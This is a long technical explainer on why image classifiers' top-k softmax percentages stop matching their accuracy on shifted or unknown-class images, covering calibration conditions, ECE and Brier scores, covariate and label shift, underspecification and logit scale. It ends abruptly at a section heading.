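# Top-k predictions on unfamiliar images: why an image classifier's confidence scores stop matching its accuracy

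## What does a ranked list of guesses with percentages claim?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a large collection of photographs that people have labelled. Many show the user a top-k list, which gives the k highest-scoring classes in order, each with a percentage beside it. Typically, k is three or five.

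Much of the research on such lists uses ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled images. In a table of results, the name usually means a smaller selection with 1,000 classes, used in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers took photographs from Flickr and other search engines and gave each one a single label, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. But a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would unfairly lose the point. So the organisers let each program name up to five classes and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label.

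This rule measures the inclusion rate, the share of images whose true label is anywhere in the list of five guesses. The order of the guesses and their percentages don't affect it. The competition reported the complement, top-5 error. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, so the best inclusion rate rose from about 72% to almost 98%. This improvement didn't require the scores to be meaningful as probabilities, since a program could have put 99% beside every first guess without changing its place in the ranking.

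### From a photograph to three percentages

The documentation of Keras, a software library for neural networks, includes an example in which the network ResNet50 classifies a photograph of an elephant. It returns "Indian elephant" with a score of 0.827, "tusker" with 0.112 and "African elephant" with 0.061. On ImageNet's validation images, which are labelled photographs kept out of training, ResNet50's first guess is right 74.9% of the time, and its top-5 list includes the true label 92.1% of the time.

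Those numbers come out of the last step of the computation. The network first produces one raw number for each class, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax formula then turns the logits z into scores between 0 and 1. In the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the score of class c is

score(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000)]

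Keras prints the scores and leaves out the logits, but the differences between the logits follow from the scores. The top logit must exceed the second by 2.00 and the third by 2.61. Their absolute level makes no difference, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves every score as it was. If the highest is set, arbitrarily, at 12, the calculation runs like this:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Softmax score | On screen |
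|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian elephant | 12.00 | 162,755 | 0.827 | 82.7% |
| Tusker | 10.00 | 22,026 | 0.112 | 11.2% |
| African elephant | 9.39 | 11,968 | 0.061 | 6.1% |
| The other 997 classes together | | 28 | 0.0001 | nothing |

Softmax exponentiates each logit, so a class whose logit is 2 higher than another's gets a score more than seven times as large. It then divides by the total, which makes the 1,000 scores sum to 1 for any image, with no entry for "none of these". Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the logits by one fitted number before softmax, which shrinks or widens the gaps between them without changing their order.

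A comment in the Keras code labels the score "probability". Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines*, instead call softmax scores "pseudoprobabilities", which need not have anything to do with the real chance of being right. They would also rather not call the top score "confidence", the usual term, because the word has no mathematical meaning there. People still use "confidence" for the softmax score of the first guess, but whether that score reflects the chance of being right has to be tested.

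### When the percentages would be true

The elephant photograph either has the label "Indian elephant" or it doesn't, so 82.7% can be right or wrong only about many pictures taken together. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. This match between scores and observed frequencies is called calibration, and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) stresses in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that one can measure it only over a dataset.

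Each percentage is also the chance that the annotators' single label for the image is the one named, which can differ from the chance that the object is in the picture. If a photograph shows both a strawberry and an apple, 50% for each may be exactly right, even though both fruits are certainly there.

A list of several percentages can be calibrated in several senses, and Gupta and colleagues set them out as separate equations. Let S be the full vector of 1,000 scores and Y the true label. The most demanding condition covers the whole vector:

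P(Y = c | S = s) = s_c, for every class c

Take all the images that receive exactly the scores s. Among them, each class has to turn up as often as its score indicates. Hardly any two photographs share all 1,000 scores, so nobody can check this directly, and researchers fall back on weaker conditions. Classwise calibration looks at one class at a time:

P(Y = c | S_c = p) = p

Here one collects every image with a score of, say, 0.112 for "tusker", regardless of the other 999 scores, and asks whether 11.2% of them have that label. For someone reading a ranked list, though, the position on the list matters more than the class. Rank-r calibration is the condition for the percentage beside the r-th guess:

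P(Y is the r-th guess | r-th highest score = p) = p

With r = 1 this is calibration of the first guess, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adopts as a slightly weaker but more practical stand-in for the whole-vector condition. The last condition concerns the list as a unit. Within-top-k calibration holds if

P(Y is among the first k guesses | sum of the first k scores = p) = p

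The three scores in the elephant list sum to 0.99986. Read as a probability, that sum means the true label is missing from the list for only about one such photograph in 7,000. This is a much stronger claim than the 82.7% at the top, and the user sees it only by adding up the scores.

Whole-vector calibration guarantees all the others, because once all the scores are fixed, so are their order and their sums. The guarantee does not run backwards. Suppose a classifier gives many images the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose the three guesses are in fact right at rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

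| | 1st guess | 2nd guess | 3rd guess | First two together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the list | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| True rate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

This is perfectly calibrated as a shortlist of three, but badly miscalibrated as advice about which class to pick. A user who acts on the first guess expects to be right seven times in ten but is right only five times. Together, the second and third guesses are right more often than their scores indicate, because the three scores and the three true rates have the same total.

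The scores at each rank can also match their accuracy while the totals do not. Suppose half the lists begin with scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and the other half with 0.6 and 0.2. The top guess is right 65% of the time in the first half and 55% in the second, while the second guess is right exactly as often as its score indicates. Across all the lists, a top score of 0.6 then corresponds to 60% accuracy. But the correct label is among the first two guesses 95% of the time when their scores total 0.9, and 75% of the time when they total 0.8. Meeting one of these conditions therefore may not establish the others, so a claim that a classifier is calibrated is incomplete without the condition that was tested.

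### Putting a number on the gap

Most studies summarise the calibration of the first guess in one figure, the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues sort the images into bins by confidence, take the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the differences with each bin weighted by its share of the images:

ECE = sum over bins of (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy − average confidence|

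With 100 invented images:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 6.5%. The classifier is overconfident in the top bin and slightly underconfident in the bottom one. Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence worse because it gives a false sense of security.

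The ECE depends on how the images are binned. If all 100 images go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.825, the accuracy is 0.77 and the ECE is only 0.055, because the underconfident images cancel part of the overconfidence in the others. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition is ambiguous about binning and about how to handle more than two classes. Gupta and colleagues propose a measure without bins to avoid this dependence. A small difference in ECE between two classifiers is therefore weak evidence, especially if different teams chose the bins. The usual ECE also covers only the first guess in the list, so a classifier could score zero even if its second and third percentages were nonsense.

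The Brier score is older and uses the scores for every class. Brier (1950) proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanting a measure that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they expected. It adds up the squared differences between each class's score and the outcome (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the rest), then averages these sums over all forecasts. The result ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. Some later papers also divide by the number of classes, including *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a large comparison of methods on unfamiliar data. Dividing by ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes the score a thousand times smaller for the same performance, so Brier scores from different papers are comparable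 only if they use the same definition.

For the list with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the undivided score is 0.14 if the first guess is right, 1.14 if the second is and 1.34 if the third is. At the true rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this averages 0.68. A classifier that gave the true rates as its scores would average 0.62, and no other scores would average lower. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE lacks this property, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, so a classifier can reach a perfect ECE with uninformative scores.

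The difference between 0.68 and 0.62 is the penalty for miscalibration, calculated as 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06. The remaining 0.62 reflects how hard it is to tell these images apart with the information the classifier has extracted. A Brier score combines the two parts, so studies tend to report it alongside ECE.

### Calibrated and accurate are different things

Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. In Brier's data, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19, where lower is better. Giving a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42. Gupta and colleagues describe the equivalent for images, a classifier that ignores the picture and gives each class its overall frequency. If the 1,000 ImageNet classes are equally common, every class gets a score of 0.1%, which is calibrated but doesn't help identify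 what is in the picture.

A classifier can become less accurate and stay calibrated if its scores fall to match. Say it is right on 80% of clear photographs, with an average confidence of 0.80, and on 45% of foggy ones. If its average confidence on the foggy ones drops to 0.45, the percentages still match its accuracy, and the user can see that these predictions are less reliable. If the average stays at 0.75, the user gets no such warning, and the ECE on those images is at least 0.30. Ovadia and colleagues treat the first pattern as the ideal. They expect accuracy to decline as images become stranger, and think the scores should spread out as it does. Evidence that classifiers make more mistakes on strange images therefore doesn't by itself show that their percentages have stopped matching their accuracy.

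### Two kinds of unfamiliar image

All the conditions above contain a probability P, which is defined over some population of images. A classifier may satisfy them all on in-distribution images, which are drawn in the same way as its training images, but violate them on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which are drawn in some other way. The same displayed percentage can therefore match the classifier's accuracy on in-distribution images but not on OOD images.

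Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two kinds of OOD input. In a shifted image, the true label is still one of the classifier's classes, but the picture looks different from the training pictures, such as an elephant in thick fog. In an unknown-class image, the true label is not one of the classifier's classes. One of their tests gives photographs of house numbers to a network trained on only ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks.

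The standard source of shifted images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used algorithms to corrupt ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways, including motion blur, snow, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 versions of the test. Each corrupted image keeps its original label, so researchers can compute accuracy and ECE just as they would on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the set for testing only, because the corruptions would no longer be unfamiliar to a network trained on them.

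Researchers use these terms differently. Ovadia and colleagues also call the first kind covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines that term more strictly, as a change in the distribution of images while the probability of each label given the image stays the same. Researchers who build detectors for OOD images often don't count the shifted kind as OOD. For example, *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on one such detector, counts a known class in odd lighting as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle it. The broader usage, which includes shifted images, fits top-k lists better because the user gets a list with percentages either way and isn't told which kind of image produced it.

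On shifted images, a classifier can in principle still meet every condition above, because the full list of 1,000 guesses includes a correct one. On unknown-class images, every guess is wrong, so the inclusion rate is zero for any k and the only calibrated score is 0% for every guess. Softmax cannot produce those scores because its outputs must sum to 1. The ECE on a set of such images equals the average confidence. The best a 1,000-class softmax classifier can do is spread its scores evenly and show 0.1% beside each guess. A fixed-length top-k list would still name k classes, whereas a prediction set could at least grow longer, since its length varies from image to image.

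## Why does calibration on familiar images not carry over to unfamiliar ones?

Calibration depends on both the classifier and the distribution of images. The classifier determines which images receive a given score, and the distribution determines how common each kind of image is. Moreo (2025) concludes from this in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a classifier is unlikely to stay well calibrated across different distributions.

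Calibration can depend heavily on which images are used for it. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, trained small networks on two collections of handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The ECE of one network, LeNet-5, was 61.9%. Temperature scaling with labelled handwritten digits only reduced it to 61.3%, whereas calibrating with labels from the house-number photographs gave an ECE of 1.0%. So this kind of network can give calibrated scores for house numbers, but calibrating it on handwritten digits isn't enough.

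### The case where calibration does carry over

The simplest setting to analyse is covariate shift in the strict sense, where only the mix of images changes. With P for the training population, Q for the new one, X for the image and Y for its label:

P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X)

Suppose that a classifier's scores equal the true label probabilities for every single image, so that s_c(x) = P(Y = c | X = x). Take all the images in the new population that receive the scores s. Then:

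Q(Y = c | S = s)
= the average of P(Y = c | X = x) over those images
= the average of s_c over those images
= s_c

The first step replaces Q with P, which covariate shift allows once the image is fixed. The second uses the assumption that the scores are correct. The third holds because all these images have the same score for class c, so their average score is that same number however the images are weighted. The result is whole-vector calibration in the new population, which implies calibration at every rank and within the top k.

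The assumption is very strong because it requires the scores to be right for every image that can occur in the new population, including images that never occurred in training. It also excludes unknown-class images, for which no softmax output is correct. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) similarly distinguishes, for predictions of quantities, between a model calibrated only on average, which may no longer fit after a covariate shift, and one calibrated for each individual input, which remains optimal.

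Calibration carries over if the score is correct for every image, but it can also carry over when scores are wrong. Dong and colleagues prove that a score corresponds to the same true rate in both populations if and only if the images sharing that score have the same average label probability in both. In their example, the input is a single number x, the score is 1 − x²/4 and the true probability is 1 − |x|/2. Training inputs centre on −0.5 and new ones on +0.5. A score of 0.75 comes from x = 1 or x = −1, and the true probability is 0.5 in both cases, so moving the inputs from left to right does not change the true rate at that score. The score of 0.75 is equally wrong before and after the shift, because the condition preserves poor calibration as well as good calibration.

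Multicalibration is a less demanding way to get the same protection. It requires calibration within many overlapping groups of inputs as well as overall. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) cites a proof that a multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated under covariate shift if the collection of groups is large enough. How large it must be depends on the shift. In *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), the grouping functions must be able to approximate the density ratio, which is how many times more common each input is in the new population than in the old. Whoever chooses the groups must therefore anticipate, at least roughly, how the images will change.

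### Two types of image, one score

An invented example shows how calibration fails. There are two labels, A and B, and two types of photograph, such as those taken by day (type 0) and by night (type 1). A type 0 photograph has label A with probability 0.9, and a type 1 photograph has it with probability 0.3. In the training population, 10% of the photographs are type 1.

Suppose the model has only one adjustable number, so it gives label A the same score for every image. The best it can do is to match the overall rate:

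0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

The list reads "A 84%, B 16%" for every picture. It is perfectly calibrated, and any test on further images from the same population would confirm this. Now the model moves to a place where 80% of the images are of type 1. There the true rate of label A is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The model still predicts "A 84%, B 16%" because it doesn't use the type of photograph. Its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.42, although the chance of label A for each type hasn't changed. The ranking is now wrong too, since B is the right answer 58% of the time.

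A model with one number per type would learn 0.9 and 0.3. Its list would read "A 90%, B 10%" for type 0 and "B 70%, A 30%" for type 1, and it would be right in both places:

| | Training population (10% type 1) | New population (80% type 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One number: average confidence | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One number: accuracy | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Two numbers: average confidence | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Two numbers: accuracy | 0.88 | 0.74 |

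The two-number model also becomes less accurate, because type 1 is harder to label, but its confidence falls by the same amount.

If q is the share of type 1 images, the one-number model is off by 0.6 × |q − 0.1|. The error can go in either direction. Where there are no type 1 images, label A is right 90% of the time, so the score of 0.84 is slightly underconfident. Covariate shift alone therefore doesn't explain why classifiers are so often overconfident on unfamiliar images.

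A real network gives images many different scores, but the same thing can happen within each group of images that share a score. If a group contains day pictures, which the network is likely to get right, and night pictures, which it is likely to get wrong, the score matches the network's accuracy only for one particular mix of the two.

### What training settles on

The one-number model ended up at 0.84 because of the way such models learn. Classifiers usually train by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This is the same as minimising the log loss, the average of −log(score of the correct label). For a model that gives label A the score p everywhere, the loss on the training population is

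−[0.84 log p + 0.16 log(1 − p)]

which is lowest at p = 0.84. On the new population the weights in this formula would be 0.42 and 0.58, and the lowest point would be at p = 0.42.

In 1982, the statistician Halbert White gave the general result for misspecified models, in which no parameter setting reproduces the true probabilities. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) sketch the derivation. As the data grow, a model's average log-likelihood approaches its expected value under the distribution that produced the data. That expected value equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Maximising the likelihood therefore leads to the model with the smallest divergence. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2024) quotes White as writing that the estimator "converges to a well defined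 limit", but he added that this limit may not be the quantity of interest.

The divergence is an average over the training distribution, so errors on images that are rare in training count for little. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out the consequences under covariate shift. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, explain his result by fitting straight lines to a curve. The line closest to the curve over the training inputs can differ drastically from the line closest to it over the test inputs. If the model can represent the curve itself, the same fit is best for both. This is because, as Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3*, the true probabilities minimize expected log loss for each input, so they also minimize the average loss over any mix of inputs.

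Shimodaira's remedy for misspecified models was importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by the density ratio. In the two-type example, type 0 images get a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 and type 1 images a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weighted rate of label A is then

0.9 × 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 8 × 0.3 = 0.42

so the one-number model learns the right score for the new place, and would now be wrong by 0.42 in the old one. Weighting changes which population the compromise favours, but the model still can't distinguish the two types. It also makes the fit depend on few examples, since 100 of every 1,000 training images now carry 80% of the weight. In practice the density ratio is usually unknown as well, which matters for weighting as a repair.

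### What a shift costs a well-specified model

A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters does reproduce the true probabilities, like the model with one number per type. Shimodaira's result for this case covered only the limit of unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended it to a finite number n of training examples. They bound the excess risk, which is how much higher the log loss on the new population is than the lowest loss any parameters could achieve. With high probability, and up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, ordinary maximum likelihood keeps it below

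Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

S is the source (training) population and T is the target (new) population. Each I is a Fisher information matrix, which describes how steeply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. If I_S is large in some direction, the training images determine that combination of parameters precisely, so the inverse I_S⁻¹ describes the uncertainty that remains after training. I_T describes how much an error in each direction raises the expected loss on the new images. The product weights the uncertainty by its effect on that loss, and the trace, Tr, adds up the results.

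For the model with one number per type, the calculation reduces to dividing each type's share in the new population by its share in training:

0.2/0.9 + 0.8/0.1 = 8.2

Without a shift, the sum would be 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2. With the shift, the model therefore needs about four times as many training images for the same guarantee. More data can make up for the shift in this model, but the one-number model stays at 0.84 with any number of images. In a well-specified model, the excess risk is also the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the scores. As it approaches zero, the scores approach the true probabilities on the new images, so the proof that calibration carries over applies to a good approximation.

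The error grows with the distance between the training and new populations. In one case that Ge and colleagues work out, a linear regression, the trace includes the squared distance between the average training input and the average new input. They also prove that even a method that knows the new inputs can improve on maximum likelihood by at most a constant factor.

Their results for misspecified models are weaker. They show that in some of these cases ordinary maximum likelihood does not reach the best parameters for the new population even with unlimited data, while the weighted version does. They also prove a bound for the weighted version, but it requires a limit on the density ratio, and their proof that the method is optimal covers only specially constructed examples.

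### Are large networks misspecified?

In the two-type example, calibration fails because the model has too few parameters. But Ge and colleagues point out that modern applications use very large and expressive models, which are therefore "approximately" well-specified. A network with millions of parameters can surely give day and night pictures different scores. If such networks are close to well-specified, their poor calibration on unfamiliar images needs another explanation.

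Gogolashvili and colleagues are more cautious because a very flexible model can still be misspecified, for instance if it can represent only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. They prove that when kernel ridge regression, which can be made extremely flexible, is misspecified, it converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, as Shimodaira's simpler models do. But they agree that more capacity brings a model closer to being well specified.

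Importance weighting can test whether large networks make the same kind of compromise as the one-number model, whose score moved from 0.84 to 0.42 under weighting. If they do, weighting should change them too. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weighting has a clear effect early in training, which then fades. After enough training, the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theory of why the effect fades when the network can separate the training data. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it has no compromise left for the weights to change.

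This counts against a simple shortage of parameters as the explanation, but not decisively. The 2018 experiments weighted whole classes, which isn't the same as a covariate shift, and measured which labels the networks chose, not their calibration. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project, found the same fading on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In its separate test of covariate shift, weighting made little difference to accuracy, though the data may have been unsuitable.

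The rival explanation is underspecification, in which many different functions fit the training data equally well and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. Suppose the training data in the two-type example contained no type 1 images. The two-number model could still represent the truth, so it would be well-specified, but its number for type 1 could be 0.3 or 0.95 without affecting the training loss. The term 0.8/0.1 in Ge and colleagues' bound would become 0.8/0, so the bound would no longer guarantee anything. They acknowledge that their proofs require the data to identify the parameters and the loss to have a single minimum, and they leave other cases to future work.

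D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an epidemic and fitted the same equations that had generated the data, so the model could not be misspecified. Early in an outbreak, the case numbers determine only the growth rate, which depends on both how fast the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. Many combinations of the two fit the early data identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

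The two diagnoses lead to different expectations:

| Change | If the model is misspecified | If the data underspecify it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with different random choices | About the same error on new images | Errors can differ, although accuracy on familiar images doesn't |
| Many more images of the same kind | The error remains | The error remains wherever these images leave the function open |
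| Importance weighting | Scores move towards the new population's rates | Little effect once the network fits every training image |
| A more flexible model | The error shrinks | No benefit from the flexibility itself |

D'Amour and colleagues tested the first row. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. They also prepared 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from a far bigger collection of images. Then they ran both groups on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

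| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

Copies that performed nearly identically on clean images differed many times as much on some corrupted ones, and a copy's accuracy on clean images did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 chose different labels for 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

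These figures measure accuracy, but one of the team's medical tests also looked at calibration. The team trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and plotted the calibration of two of them. The two curves were almost the same for the four types of camera in the training data, but markedly different for a fifth type that the networks had never encountered. A hospital that had tested both networks on its existing cameras would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. The evidence is limited to two networks and 287 images from the new camera, but the difference is what we would expect from underspecification and not from a shortage of parameters that both networks shared.

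However, the seed explains only a small part of the failure. On pixelated images, the copies of ResNet-50 lost 56 points of accuracy on average, and the standard deviation between them was only 2.4 points. They may fail alike because they share an architecture and training method, even if the training data don't determine how they should classify pixelated images. That would still be underspecification, but retraining with new seeds would hardly reveal it. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator, since changing the seed produces only some of the functions that fit the training data.

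Underspecification therefore seems the better explanation for large networks, though misspecification may still contribute. However, underspecification allows for scores that are too low as easily as scores that are too high, so it does not explain why networks tend towards high confidence. That depends on how they extrapolate.

### When the label probabilities themselves change

So far the probability of a label given the image has stayed fixed. If it changes, even a classifier with perfect scores for the training population becomes miscalibrated. The best-understood case is label shift, in which the classes become more or less common while the images within each class look the same as before:

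P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y)

Moreo associates covariate shift with predicting effects from causes, and label shift with predicting causes from effects. Diagnosis is of the second kind, because a disease causes the shadows on an X-ray. He describes a classifier for lung X-rays that is in use when a pandemic makes a form of pneumonia more common. By Bayes' rule, each correct probability has to change in proportion to how much more common its class has become:

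Q(Y = c | X = x) is proportional to P(Y = c | X = x) × Q(Y = c) / P(Y = c)

Suppose 10% of the training patients had pneumonia and 50% of the new patients do. A scan that rightly received a score of 20% should now get 69%, because more of the people with such scans are ill. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best way to recalibrate after a label shift is to apply the best recalibration for the training population and then a correction of this kind.

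Label shift can also reorder a list. Suppose the elephant photograph's three scores, with "African elephant" last at 6.1%, were correct for the training population. Suppose also that African elephants, relative to the other two classes, are 50 times as common in a user's pictures from Kenya as in the training population. The correct list for the same photograph would then be African elephant 76%, Indian elephant 21% and tusker 3%.

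Label shift and covariate shift are easy to confuse because the class frequencies can change in both. In the two-type example, label A went from 84% of images to 42%, but this was covariate shift. The images with label A also changed in appearance, as type 1 went from 4% of them to 57%, so the correction for label shift would give the wrong answer.

Other changes fit neither definition. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. In images collected this way, an unmarked lesion is probably harmless because a doctor has already looked at it. If the network examines patients before any doctor does, all the lesions are unmarked, and the same picture is more likely to show cancer. A larger or better-fitted model wouldn't help, because using the ink was the right way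 to predict the training labels.

### When blur removes the evidence

Blur, fog and low resolution raise a different problem, because they can destroy the information that separates one class from another. Suppose blur makes the photographs of type 0 and type 1 look identical. The correct score for label A on a blurred picture then depends on the mix of scenes behind the blur, so it is 0.84 at the first location and 0.42 at the second. The blurred photographs therefore don't satisfy the definition of covariate shift, even though the sharp ones do. No classifier that receives only the blurred picture can be calibrated at both locations, however many parameters it has, because it has no information about where the picture came from.

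A classifier can be calibrated on a single population of images even when lost information makes errors unavoidable. If a blurred animal is equally likely to be a wolf or a husky, a score of 50% for each is correct. A network trained on sharp photographs has had little chance to learn this, because its training images seldom contain such cases.

A corruption may also destroy less information than a network's errors suggest. A network may give a wrong answer on ImageNet-C because the evidence is gone or because it failed to use the evidence that remains. Comparing several observers on the same images helps to separate these causes. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found that people were considerably better than three networks at recognising objects in distorted pictures, and that the networks' answers became concentrated in a few categories as random noise increased.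 In the tests by D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50 recognised 10.0% of the images with the strongest motion blur, while BiT recognised 51.5%. So for at least four in ten of these images, ResNet-50 failed to recognise the object even though the blur had left enough evidence to identify it.

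## Why can a network be confident about an image unlike any it was trained on?

Underspecification means that a network could give an unfamiliar image almost any scores, so something else must push the top score up. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its average confidence was 0.949 on new photographs of those classes and 0.800 on house numbers, where every guess is wrong. On three other collections of photographs, it was between 0.738 and 0.764. An explanation has to account for why confidence falls on unfamiliar images and why it still stays far too high.

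### No class for anything else

Softmax scores sum to 1 for every image, so a network can't lower its score for one class without raising it for others. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) calls this closed set recognition, as opposed to open set recognition, in which a system must also be able to reject unknown objects.

The scores also depend only on the differences between the logits. If another image produced logits all 10 lower than the elephant photograph's, the user would see the same list, even though the network may have found much less support for every class.

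This doesn't by itself make a network confident, since equal logits would give each of 1,000 classes 0.1%. If the other 999 logits are equal, a class needs a logit 6.9 higher than the rest to get 50%, and 9.1 higher to get 90%. With three classes, a lead of 2.9 is enough for 90%.

In trained networks, the top logit is routinely far ahead of the second. *ADS-C* (2026) measured this lead in classifiers for three collections of photographs and found medians of 14.4 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 5.5 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 8.3 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). With ten classes, a lead of 14.4 leaves at most 0.0005% of the probability for the other nine combined. It is harder to explain why the logits lie so far apart, and why they often stay apart on unfamiliar images.

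### The same ranking at a different scale

Multiplying all the logits by the same number changes the scores but not the order of the guesses:

| Logits | 1st guess | 2nd guess | 3rd guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first guess scores 2.7 times as high as the second. Tripling the logits cubes that ratio, to about 20.

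The scale comes largely from the layer before the logits. By that point the network has turned the picture into a list of numbers called features, each of which measures how strongly some learned pattern is present. Every class has a matching list of weights, and its logit is the sum of the features multiplied by those weights. With z for the features and w_c for the weights of class c, and leaving out a small constant called the bias:

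logit_c = w_c · z = |w_c| × |z| × cos(angle between w_c and z)

The length of the feature list, |z|, is the same for every class, so the direction of z decides which classes rank highest if the weight lists have similar lengths, as they tend to in trained networks. The length decides how far apart the classes' logits are. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that |z| plays the same role as the temperature in temperature scaling. Doubling |z| has the same effect as halving the temperature. Temperature scaling uses one temperature for all images, but |z| varies between images, and training gives it a sensible value only for images like the training ones.

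Training also tends to increase the scale of the logits. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that once a network ranks the correct class first, scaling up its logits always reduces the log loss. Going from 2, 1, 0 to 6, 3, 0 cuts the loss on that image from 0.41 to 0.05 without changing the guess. When Wei, Xie and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average norm of its logit vector kept growing, on CIFAR-10 photographs and on house numbers that were not in the training data.

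In one example, a network gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a familiar image and an unfamiliar one. A network of the same design, trained with a loss that ignores the length of the logit vector, gave the familiar image 0.66 and the unfamiliar one 0.14, where 0.10 is the lowest possible confidence with ten classes. So the scale of the logits probably accounts for much of the excess confidence. But the changed loss also affects which features the network learns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

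### The ReLU theorem

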